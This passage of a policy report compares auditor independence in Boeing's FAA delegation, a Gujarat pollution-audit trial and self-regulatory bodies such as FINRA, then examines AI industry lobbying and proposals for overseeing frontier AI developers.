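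Alternating weeks is a sensible test, because both sets of inspectors see aircraft from the same factories. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the results and had a strong reason to be careful until it got its authority back. The FAA's announcement also gave no figures. The test covered the quality of finished aircraft, so it provides little evidence of whether a Boeing employee would now report a dangerous design.

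### A randomized trial in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomized trial of auditors' incentives at industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and studied 473 plants, about half of which they randomly assigned to a new audit system.

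Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution in the plant's air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

Even so, plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, about $200 to $300. Plants in the ordinary system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

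The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. The researchers had raised this money for the study, so the plants did not pay.
3. Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen but not when.
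4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers first calculated a difference for each pollutant:

Difference = (auditor's reading − re-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of the re-check readings

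They averaged these differences separately for water and air, then averaged the two results. An auditor whose readings matched the re-checks exactly would score zero. A negative score meant the auditor had reported too little pollution.

Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked plants in the ordinary system without notice. Auditors there had reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations too low on average, and in 29% of audits they had falsely reported readings below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were only just below it, probably because a very clean result might have looked suspicious.

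Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, a fall of about 80%. About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants they audited was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once, and these firms reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. The new system therefore didn't get more truthful reports simply by attracting more honest auditors.

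### What the trial can and cannot show

The researchers introduced the new system as a package, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus improved reporting further in the second year. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-checks, a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor. Re-checks alone would be weak if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would get more business. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. This reasoning is convincing, but a regulator that adopted only one or two parts could not count on anything like an 80% reduction.

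The trial was also short, and it covered small and medium-sized plants in two regions. Auditors might behave differently once they had years to learn how the re-checks worked. Duflo and colleagues caution that the findings may not apply to other industries or countries.

The conflict of interest exists in the United States, where public companies pay the firms that audit their accounts and borrowers often pay the agencies that rate their debt. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing the ratings of an agency paid by the companies it rated with those of an agency paid by investors. The gap between the ratings was larger where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

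But a similar reform could have a much smaller effect on US companies. Gujarat's ordinary audits were so unreliable that the regulator barely reviewed them, which left a lot of room for improvement. Large US audit firms also have to worry about lawsuits and their reputations. The trial is good evidence that auditors respond to who hires and pays them, but it is a poor guide to how often American auditors misreport.

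### What makes an auditor independent

Five features of an audit system seem to matter most, and Boeing's unit and the two systems in Gujarat differed on nearly all of them.

| | Boeing's unit when the FAA approved the MAX | Ordinary audits in Gujarat | New audits in Gujarat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspector | Boeing | The plant | Researchers, at random |
| Who pays | Boeing | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed rate |
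| Who re-checks the work | A small FAA office | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings |
| Who sees the findings | Boeing, and the FAA where rules required it | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator |
| What happens to a lax inspector | Little, while a strict one risked pressure from managers | Loss of certificate, on paper | Lower pay in the second year, and perhaps no further work |

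Taking the choice of auditor away from the company probably does more than making it change auditors regularly. Three former SEC chairmen supported compulsory rotation in 2002, but Congress instead created a board to oversee auditors. Gujarat already had a form of rotation, but false reports were still common. A plant that must replace its auditor every three years can choose another lenient one.

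The industry could still pay for audits if a regulator charged every company a compulsory fee and used the money to pay auditors. No auditor would then lose income by reporting a violation. The Gujarat trial did not test this, because the researchers raised the money themselves, but the auditors' incentives would be much the same. The fee has to cover the actual cost of the work. Regulators can also use market prices to identify inadequate audits, since an audit that costs less than the required tests is unlikely to include them.

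Re-checks are easiest when the original finding is a measurement that someone else can repeat, as when a second team samples the same chimney ten days later. It's much harder to re-check a judgement that pilots will understand new software, and private verifiers of AI systems would face the same difficulty. In such cases the regulator may need to repeat some of the company's tests itself, or at least see all the results, including unfavourable ones. The re-checkers also need to be independent. Gujarat's colleges could not audit these plants themselves, so they had no business to lose by contradicting an auditor.

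Inspectors need both a duty to report problems directly to the regulator and a reason to report them truthfully. At Boeing, some representatives made accurate observations that never reached the FAA. Gujarat's regulator received every audit under both systems, but many of those done under the ordinary system were false.

Penalties matter for the company as well as the inspector. In 2015 the FAA settled 13 enforcement cases with Boeing. In some of them, it had found that employees who were supposed to represent the agency were representing the company. Boeing paid $12 million and risked another $24 million if it broke the agreement. The House staff compared this with Boeing's gross profits of more than $80 billion over roughly the same period as the violations. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and it penalized violations surprisingly often when it had evidence,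 so plants had a reason to cut their pollution once the regulator could believe the audits.

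## Industry bodies that regulate under a government agency

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes binding rules for an industry and punishes companies that break them, under the supervision of a government agency. This gives it more power than Boeing's representatives or Gujarat's auditors, who checked companies against rules that a government had written. The best-known SRO is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers under the SEC. Congress has also used similar arrangements for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

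SROs have looked more attractive since *Trump v. Slaughter*. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) accepts that the President can now control any supervising agency, but argues that an SRO can still be independent because its private board is "beyond presidential removal power". Whether he is right depends on what the supervising agency can do to the board and how much power the courts will let a private body have.

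### How FINRA works

A brokerage firm that deals with the public generally has to join FINRA, so expulsion can put it out of business. Member firms fund FINRA through fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. The board has 12 public governors, who may not have a material business relationship with a member firm, and 10 industry governors, who must have a current or recent tie to one.

FINRA's staff draft new rules, usually with advice from industry committees, and the board votes on them. FINRA then files each rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and approves or rejects it. The SEC can also add to, change or delete FINRA's rules on its own initiative, but according to Thomas it rarely does.

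FINRA's examiners visit member firms regularly, and riskier firms more often. Most disciplinary cases end in a settlement. In February 2026, for example, the New York firm Velocity Capital accepted a censure and a $125,000 fine (FINRA, 2026). A firm that contests the charges goes before a panel, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court.

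Contested cases can take many years. Anthony and Christine Cantone began one-year suspensions in April 2026, in a case whose number dates from 2013. They were suspended for failing to tell investors that a key participant in a project had not met earlier obligations.

### The electricity grid and company audits

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the companies that generate and transmit electricity. Congress made such standards compulsory in 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises NERC and approves its budget, which electricity customers ultimately fund. Industry representatives elect NERC's trustees, but the trustees must be independent of the industry.

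FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject, but it can't write the standard itself. Thomas adds that FERC can't impose consequences if NERC's response is inadequate. FERC has more control over penalties. NERC must send it the record of each case and wait about a month before a penalty takes effect, which gives FERC time to intervene.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit public companies. Congress created it in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. By statute it is a private nonprofit corporation, but it isn't a self-regulatory organization (SRO), because auditors don't run it. The SEC appoints its five members, and only two of them may be accountants. Public companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory charge, so audit firms can't threaten its income.

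| | FINRA | NERC | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising agency | SEC | FERC | SEC |
| Who chooses the board | Member firms and the board itself | Industry representatives | SEC |
| Can the agency order a rule? | Yes, or write one itself | Yes, but NERC writes the draft | Yes, or write one itself |
| Can it edit a rule? | Yes | No, it can only approve a standard or send it back | Yes |
| Can it veto the budget? | No, but it can block changes in fees | Yes | Yes |
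| Can it remove board members? | Only for misconduct or failure to enforce the rules, after a hearing | The statute gives it no express power to do so | Yes, at will since *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) |

### The limits on private power

The private nondelegation doctrine limits how much public authority Congress can give a private body. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) defines it as requiring an accountable government agency to keep the final power to approve, reject or modify the private body's actions.

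FINRA's opponents have combined this doctrine with the rules on appointing government officers. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* describes the result as a dilemma. If FINRA is private, Congress may have given it too much authority. If it is part of the government, its hearing officers exercise executive power without having been appointed as the Constitution requires.

Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, has made both arguments. In March 2022, FINRA fined it $2.3 million and ordered its expulsion for charging customers unreasonable fees. These included $1,500 to withdraw a securities certificate, according to AltsWire's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Alpine's Challenge to FINRA's Authority*. In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington found that Alpine was likely to win its argument that FINRA couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An expelled firm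 may collapse before the review is finished, so winning later would help it little. FINRA then changed its rules to require SEC review first, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's broader challenge.

One judge, Justin Walker, would have gone further. He objected that the SEC "does not control FINRA's investigations, its prosecutions, or its initial adjudications", according to Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together*. His objection applies to every FINRA case, not just expulsions.

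In April 2026, Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of Alpine's suit. She held that FINRA is a private body, that none of its staff or board members are officers of the United States, and that the President therefore has no constitutional authority to supervise it. She also stressed that the SEC can change any FINRA rule and reverse almost any FINRA decision. Alpine's lawyer said the company would appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

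Howell relied partly on FINRA's origins in a brokers' association that began in 1939 "without any government intervention". That phrase overstates the association's independence from government, because the association registered under a 1938 statute that Congress passed to let such groups regulate brokers. Her point about the SEC's powers is much stronger.

Howell did not decide whether firms facing FINRA penalties are entitled to a jury. She held that Alpine would have to take that claim directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC must go before a jury when it seeks fines for securities fraud. If the same rule applied to FINRA, its panels could no longer impose many of their fines. In another 2026 case, *Smith v. SEC*, a different appeals court let FINRA discipline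 a firm's owner who had never registered with it. The judges in that case also raised the jury question, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*.

### The horse-racing cases

The most serious threat to SROs comes from the regulation of horse racing. In 2020 Congress gave a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the power to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety under the FTC's supervision.

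In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, held that the FTC had too little control over the authority's rules. Within weeks, Congress gave the FTC the power to cancel, add to or modify any rule, copying the SEC's power over FINRA's rules. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking process have upheld it, as FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) explains.

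The courts disagree about enforcement. The authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, conduct searches, impose fines and ask courts for injunctions without the FTC's prior approval. A trainer can appeal to an administrative law judge and ask the FTC to review the result, but a suspension doesn't automatically stop during the appeal. In June 2026, the Fifth Circuit held that review after the fact was not real oversight and declared the enforcement provisions unconstitutional. It rejected the comparison with FINRA because the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, cancel FINRA's registration and remove its directors, and the FTC has none of these powers over the racing authority.

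The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, had upheld the same provisions in December 2025. Its chief judge, Jeffrey Sutton, wrote that the authority "yields to FTC supervision and lacks the final say", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). He reasoned that the FTC could use its rulemaking power to restrain the authority's investigations and penalties.

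The Fifth Circuit seems right about the practical effect, since a trainer who wins an appeal can't get back the races she missed. But the Sixth Circuit's answer is fair if the FTC could write a rule requiring its own approval before a suspension begins. Congress could avoid the dispute by putting that requirement in the statute, much as it did for NERC's penalties.

The Fifth Circuit suspended its own ruling, so the law remained in force in most states in July 2026. The states that lost in the Sixth Circuit had already asked the Supreme Court to hear their case, and the authority planned to appeal the Fifth Circuit's decision. The direct conflict between the two appeals courts gives the Supreme Court a strong reason to review the issue.

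### Whether *Slaughter* reaches private boards

The majority in *Slaughter* did not discuss private regulators like FINRA, but its reasoning gives their opponents new arguments. Roberts's broad definition of executive power seems to cover FINRA's work, because FINRA enforces federal securities law as well as its own rules. He also wrote that the power to sue on the government's behalf "may not be cleaved off from the Executive Branch".

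That last statement is most dangerous for the racing authority, which can seek an injunction in court. FINRA is safer. A federal appeals court held in 2011 that it can't even sue to collect its own fines, so its main penalty is exclusion from the industry.

The Supreme Court left a possible exception for functions traditionally performed outside the executive branch, which also gives FINRA some support. FINRA's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) describes its work as part of a "centuries-old tradition of securities self-regulation". New York's brokers made rules for themselves in 1792, so FINRA has a better historical argument than NERC or any SRO for a new industry.

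Some critics think the Appointments Clause should apply to SROs even though they are private. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that anyone with a continuing position and significant federal authority is an officer, whoever employs them, because otherwise Congress could escape any constitutional limit by giving the work to a corporation. The argument is strong, but courts have so far rejected it. If the Supreme Court accepted it, the President, a department head or a court would have to appoint the board of any SRO with that much power, and the President could probably insist on the power to remove its members too.

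For now, FINRA operates as a private body. In FINRA's *OHO Order 26-13* (2026), a hearing officer rejected a constitutional challenge, citing earlier court rulings that FINRA is not an arm of the state. The order carries little weight on that question because FINRA employs the hearing officer and Howell's ruling came two months before *Slaughter*.

### How well these bodies have worked

FINRA's critics disagree about whether it is too lenient or too harsh. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it over investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said its fines were so low that some large firms would rather pay them occasionally than spend enough on compliance.

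FINRA obtained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA did not use the label on any firm in the first year. SLCG used public data on customer complaints and regulatory history to identify at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises lawyers in investment disputes and may have an interest in making FINRA look lax, but others can check its list because the data are public.

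Brokers complain about FINRA's disciplinary process. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents some of them, told Financial Planning that the SEC's review is "symbolic at best" because it depends on the evidence in FINRA's record. The SEC sometimes reverses FINRA. It once cancelled $1.6 million in fines against Scottsdale Capital Advisors and three of its officers, but the firm's lawyers called this "extremely rare" in The Wealth Advisor's *SEC Rebukes FINRA On $1.6 Million Broker Fine*. A low reversal rate could mean that FINRA usually gets cases right or that the SEC doesn't look hard enough.

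NERC's record suggests that an SRO works faster when its supervisor sets a deadline. After gunmen attacked a California substation in 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a physical security standard, and NERC met the deadline. NERC acted much more slowly on cold weather. After freezing temperatures caused blackouts in Texas in 2011, FERC and NERC staff recommended better winter preparation, but NERC issued only voluntary guidance. A much worse storm in February 2021 led to blackouts and more than 200 deaths in Texas, and NERC's first binding cold-weather standards took effect only in 2023. FERC shares the blame because it could have ordered a standard years earlier.

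In 2015 the audit firm KPMG, which had done badly in PCAOB inspections, hired a PCAOB official who brought confidential inspection plans with him. Over the next two years, a PCAOB employee who wanted a job at KPMG leaked more lists of audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG staff used the lists to go back over those audits before the inspectors arrived. The scheme ended after a KPMG partner reported it in 2017. In 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50 million for the scheme and for its auditors' cheating on training exams.

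The leak undermined the inspections much as warning Gujarat's auditors about a re-check would have undermined the re-check. The PCAOB's funding couldn't prevent the leak, because although KPMG had no control over the board's budget, it could offer jobs to the board's staff, the same inducement that seems to have swayed patent examiners.

Republicans in Congress later tried to abolish the PCAOB, arguing that it duplicated the SEC's work and cost too much. The leak was not their main reason. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have moved the PCAOB's duties into the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian ruled that it didn't qualify for the simple-majority budget procedure.

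### Whether a private board escapes the President

The PCAOB is the most direct test of Thomas's claim, and its private form gave its members little protection. The SEC replaced the whole board in December 2017, dismissed its chair in June 2021, and obtained the resignation of the next chair in July 2025. Each change came within a year of a new President taking office, although the KPMG leak gave the SEC a separate reason in 2017. Because the SEC can dismiss the PCAOB's members, the board is no more independent than the SEC, whose commissioners the President can now dismiss.

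FINRA's board is better protected because the SEC doesn't choose its governors and can remove one only after a hearing and specific findings. No President has tested this protection. A President could dismiss SEC commissioners who refused to try to remove a governor, but their successors would still need evidence that could hold up in court.

However, a President can influence FINRA without removing anyone. He could have the SEC reject FINRA's new rules, delete old ones or overturn its penalties. Knowing this, FINRA's leaders may avoid rules and cases that the White House would dislike. A private board also can't protect a company from a hostile President, because the SEC can investigate the company directly.

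The board might do more to expose favouritism, because if FINRA has already penalized a firm that a President wants to protect, the SEC would have to overturn the penalty in a written decision. This safeguard depends on FINRA being able to start cases without the SEC's permission, which Judge Walker thought unconstitutional.

Thomas wants to strengthen the board of a future SRO by letting only the board remove its members. That would make the board more independent than FINRA's, but it could help a company in the Fifth Circuit argue that the SRO had no lawful power to punish it. The Fifth Circuit counted the SEC's power to remove FINRA's directors as one reason FINRA's legal position was stronger than the racing authority's. Thomas's plan would keep another power the court listed, because the supervising agency could enforce the rules itself. The Sixth Circuit would probably accept such a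 board, because it upheld the racing authority even though the FTC can't remove its directors.

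## How AI companies influence the rules for frontier AI

A private board for AI might be free of the President's control but still depend on AI companies for money, staff and information. Those companies already try to shape federal policy by lobbying, funding candidates, hiring officials and writing their own safety standards and plans for regulation.

### Why this industry may be prone to capture

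*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, argues that regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI meets all these conditions. A handful of developers own the computing power and the unpublished test results that a regulator would need to judge a new model.

University researchers can't easily fill the gap, because many of them need the companies' computers to study large models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point worked for, or received money from, a big technology company. It also reports that a 2024 article on "evidence-based" AI policy did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had industry ties.

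The government can't match developers' pay, so it struggles to hire its own experts. It also wants to buy the companies' products. Tony Samp, a lobbyist whose clients include OpenAI, called the US government "a gigantic potential customer" and a "public validator" of new technology, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC*. An agency that relies on a developer's models has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer. In 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant relayed press reports that the administration was discussing taking stakes in leading AI companies. Such stakes would give the government a direct interest in the companies' profits.

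AI companies would not be the only ones lobbying an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, schools and healthcare providers, and that they could all try to influence a central regulator. Many of them would probably want stricter limits than the developers do.

### What experts thought in 2024

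*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, an early study of the subject by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI at the time of the interviews, in January and February 2024.

In 15 of the interviews, experts described agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider. For example, companies told officials that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. Experts mentioned direct advocacy in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and selective release of information in nine. Most experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors.

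Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured US AI policy. But there were few rules to capture at the time, and interviews can't show whether the influence worked. One expert thought developers weren't seeking protection from competitors because they had not yet sold their products successfully. That reason had weakened by late 2025, when, according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, Anthropic was projecting annualized revenue of $20 billion to $26 billion for the following year.

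Birhane, Angius and colleagues are much more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They searched 100 news articles for 27 "mechanisms" of capture, found 249 instances, and urged policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. But their mechanisms include exaggerating what AI can do and complaining about unfair rules, neither of which necessarily changes policy. The coding also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and before they discussed their differences, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* is a useful catalogue of tactics but, as it says, it doesn't measure how much capture there is.

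### Lobbying and public comments

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

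The specialist developers spend less on lobbying, but their spending is growing quickly. Anthropic spent $3.1 million in 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, according to Quartz (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent another $2.11 million in the third quarter and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, the highest quarterly figure for each. Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), though it also lobbied on taxes, privacy and many other subjects.

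These figures don't show what the companies got for their money. Amba Kak, who advised the FTC under President Biden and now co-directs the AI Now Institute, said the industry had clearly lost its fight to have Congress block state AI laws, but she thought the companies had still done well because little else had changed. She attributed the lack of binding rules to their lobbying (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article relaying a Financial Times report). But the President and the Republican majority in Congress already preferred light regulation, so the lobbying may have made little difference.

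*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Companies' comments cited less evidence than other groups' comments, the opposite of what we would expect if companies were swamping agencies with technical material. Comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as company comments of the same length. Universities cited research about eight times as often as companies did.

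So public comments are probably not how developers exploit their advantage in knowledge. But that advantage comes largely from unpublished information, which a count of citations can't measure. Trade associations also cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies, so some companies may leave the detailed arguments to their associations. Tran and colleagues did not test whether the evidence agencies received changed their decisions.

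### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies, executives and investors spent far more on the 2026 midterm elections than the developers spent on lobbying. The two main networks of political committees focused on AI policy took opposite sides. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation in place of state AI laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First supports candidates who favour stricter oversight. Its affiliate Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

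NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results, which it published when two of the races were still undecided:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress supported | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 | 10 |

The win rates are a poor guide to influence because Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats. Some of its most expensive efforts failed. It spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate who lost in South Carolina, a strongly Republican state. It also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida but endorsed state AI rules that its donors opposed.

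Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. The group spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. The result may discourage other politicians from proposing AI rules, much as Gordon and Hafer argued that a company's political spending shows a regulator how hard it will fight. But after OpenAI employees objected, Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million.

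Voters may matter more to Congress than this money does, and in an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. But opponents of regulation have an easier task than supporters, because a bill must pass the House, usually win 60 votes in the Senate, and get the President's signature. A few friendly senators could be enough to block or weaken a bill, even if most of the candidates the industry supported do nothing to help.

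### Jobs and financial interests

The evidence on staff moves is mostly individual cases. A top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum in 2023, according to Wei and colleagues. In France, the former digital minister Cédric O joined the AI developer Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the European Union's AI Act that would have benefited the company.

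In a sample of 100 news articles, Birhane and colleagues found ten prominent cases of people moving between government and the AI industry, six of them in the United States. In four of the ten, the officials owned part of a company while in office. A sample of news articles can't show how common such moves are or whether they affected any decision.

Some of the experts interviewed in 2024 expected more officials to leave for the industry once AI rules existed, because companies would want to hire the people who had written them. One, who compared AI to nuclear power in the 1950s, thought few credible AI policy leaders had no ties to the industry and would not later seek a job in it. The study of patent examiners suggests that such moves to industry would matter most if staff at an AI regulator had to decide, with little publicity, whether a developer's safety tests were good enough while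 hoping to work for that developer later.

### Nvidia's exports to China

Nvidia supplies chips to frontier AI developers, and US export controls determine which chips it can sell to Chinese developers. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips made by Nvidia and its competitor AMD, and that some of the approved buyers and assemblers had links to suppliers of China's military.

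This episode meets some, but not all, of Carpenter and Moss's three requirements for proving capture:

- The public interest. A critic could say that the United States should not license advanced chips to companies that help China's military. That is clear enough to argue about, but defenders could reply that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.
- The shift. Policy clearly moved towards what Nvidia wanted. Whether it moved away from the public interest depends on the first point. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had stopped H200 shipments to China.
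- The industry's role. Huang plainly wanted the change and worked for it. But President Trump may have had his own commercial or diplomatic reasons, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the lobbying caused it.

Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, for suspected chip smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Nvidia may have got Commerce to back off, or the case may have become serious enough for prosecutors. A spokesman said Commerce had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions.

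There is good evidence that Nvidia had unusual access, but not enough to prove regulatory capture. If Huang's lobbying changed the policy, it probably did so through the President, with whom he had cultivated a close relationship. An export regulator whose members the President could not dismiss would have been better placed to refuse.

### Why developers ask for regulation

Developers wrote safety frameworks for themselves before Congress passed any law on frontier AI. These frameworks list the dangers a company will test for and the precautions it will take. Several of the experts interviewed in 2024 worried that the frameworks set the agenda for regulation. The advocacy group ARI says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers has since abandoned or worked around some of its own commitments. If a law only required companies to follow their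 own frameworks, they could weaken it by rewriting the frameworks.

In the summer of 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a plan for government-backed oversight of frontier AI. Critics suspect the companies want to keep out competitors. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that large developers already have the lawyers and technical staff to get through a complicated certification process, while startups do not. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that their competitors would have to pay for it too.

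There are reasons to doubt this explanation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. Another expert thought legal barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. All three plans also focus on the most powerful models, which few startups can build. The explanation would be more convincing if the developers opposed exemptions for small companies or lobbied for rules that covered much weaker models.

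A company might instead want a federal law because it would override stricter state laws. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI, and Leading the Future openly campaigns for a single national framework. The test of this motive is whether a developer still supports a federal law that leaves stricter state laws in force. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, may soon provide such a test, because Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws.

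Some companies may support regulation because they believe their technology is dangerous. Anthropic gave about $40 million to help elect supporters of stricter oversight, which is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid regulation, but it could still expect the rules to hurt its competitors more. A company would give better evidence of sincerity by supporting provisions that could seriously hurt its business, such as letting an agency block its next model, and by lobbying for them in private as well as in public. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that supported AI regulation publicly were much less supportive in private.

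Outsiders can rarely check this, because companies filing federal lobbying reports list the bills they discussed but don't have to say which side they took. Congress could fix that by requiring companies to state their position on each bill.

### Government pressure on developers

The government can also use its power against a developer it dislikes. In June 2026, the administration used export controls to stop the release of Anthropic's Fable model, citing cybersecurity, and it asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. It later lifted the restrictions on Anthropic. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme. No statute sets out when a developer needs permission or how it can appeal.

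Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that Anthropic had paid for a campaign to elect supporters of stricter regulation, which the administration opposed, while OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife had given $50 million, mainly to Republican campaigns. But the government intervened against both companies, and the cybersecurity concerns may have been genuine, so this spending doesn't establish that the President was punishing an opponent. The government restricted Anthropic but made a request of OpenAI, which could reflect differences between their models.

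Outsiders can't easily tell how AI companies influence the rules for frontier AI, because the administration has mostly acted through decisions about particular companies. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, compared this to sending letters to one company instead of making rules that apply to everyone. The FTC has also sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for information about safety incidents and privacy. These demands may be justified, but since *Slaughter* the President can dismiss the commissioners who decide how to pursue them. Justice Gorsuch raised a similar worry, that a President could use several agencies against the same company.

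A developer that depends on the President's goodwill has a strong reason to donate, lobby and avoid criticizing him, so government pressure can also increase industry influence. ARI wants a law that specifies in advance when the government may restrict or pause a model, and by what procedure. If every developer had to meet the same published test, special treatment would be easier to detect.

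## Proposals for a body to oversee frontier AI developers

As of December 2026, no US agency licenses frontier AI developers, and no federal law requires them to get approval before they release a model. Members of Congress, AI companies and outside groups have proposed ways to change this. Most plans rely on officials whom the President can dismiss, so they differ mainly in who tests the models, who can stop a release and what happens to state laws.

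### Present oversight

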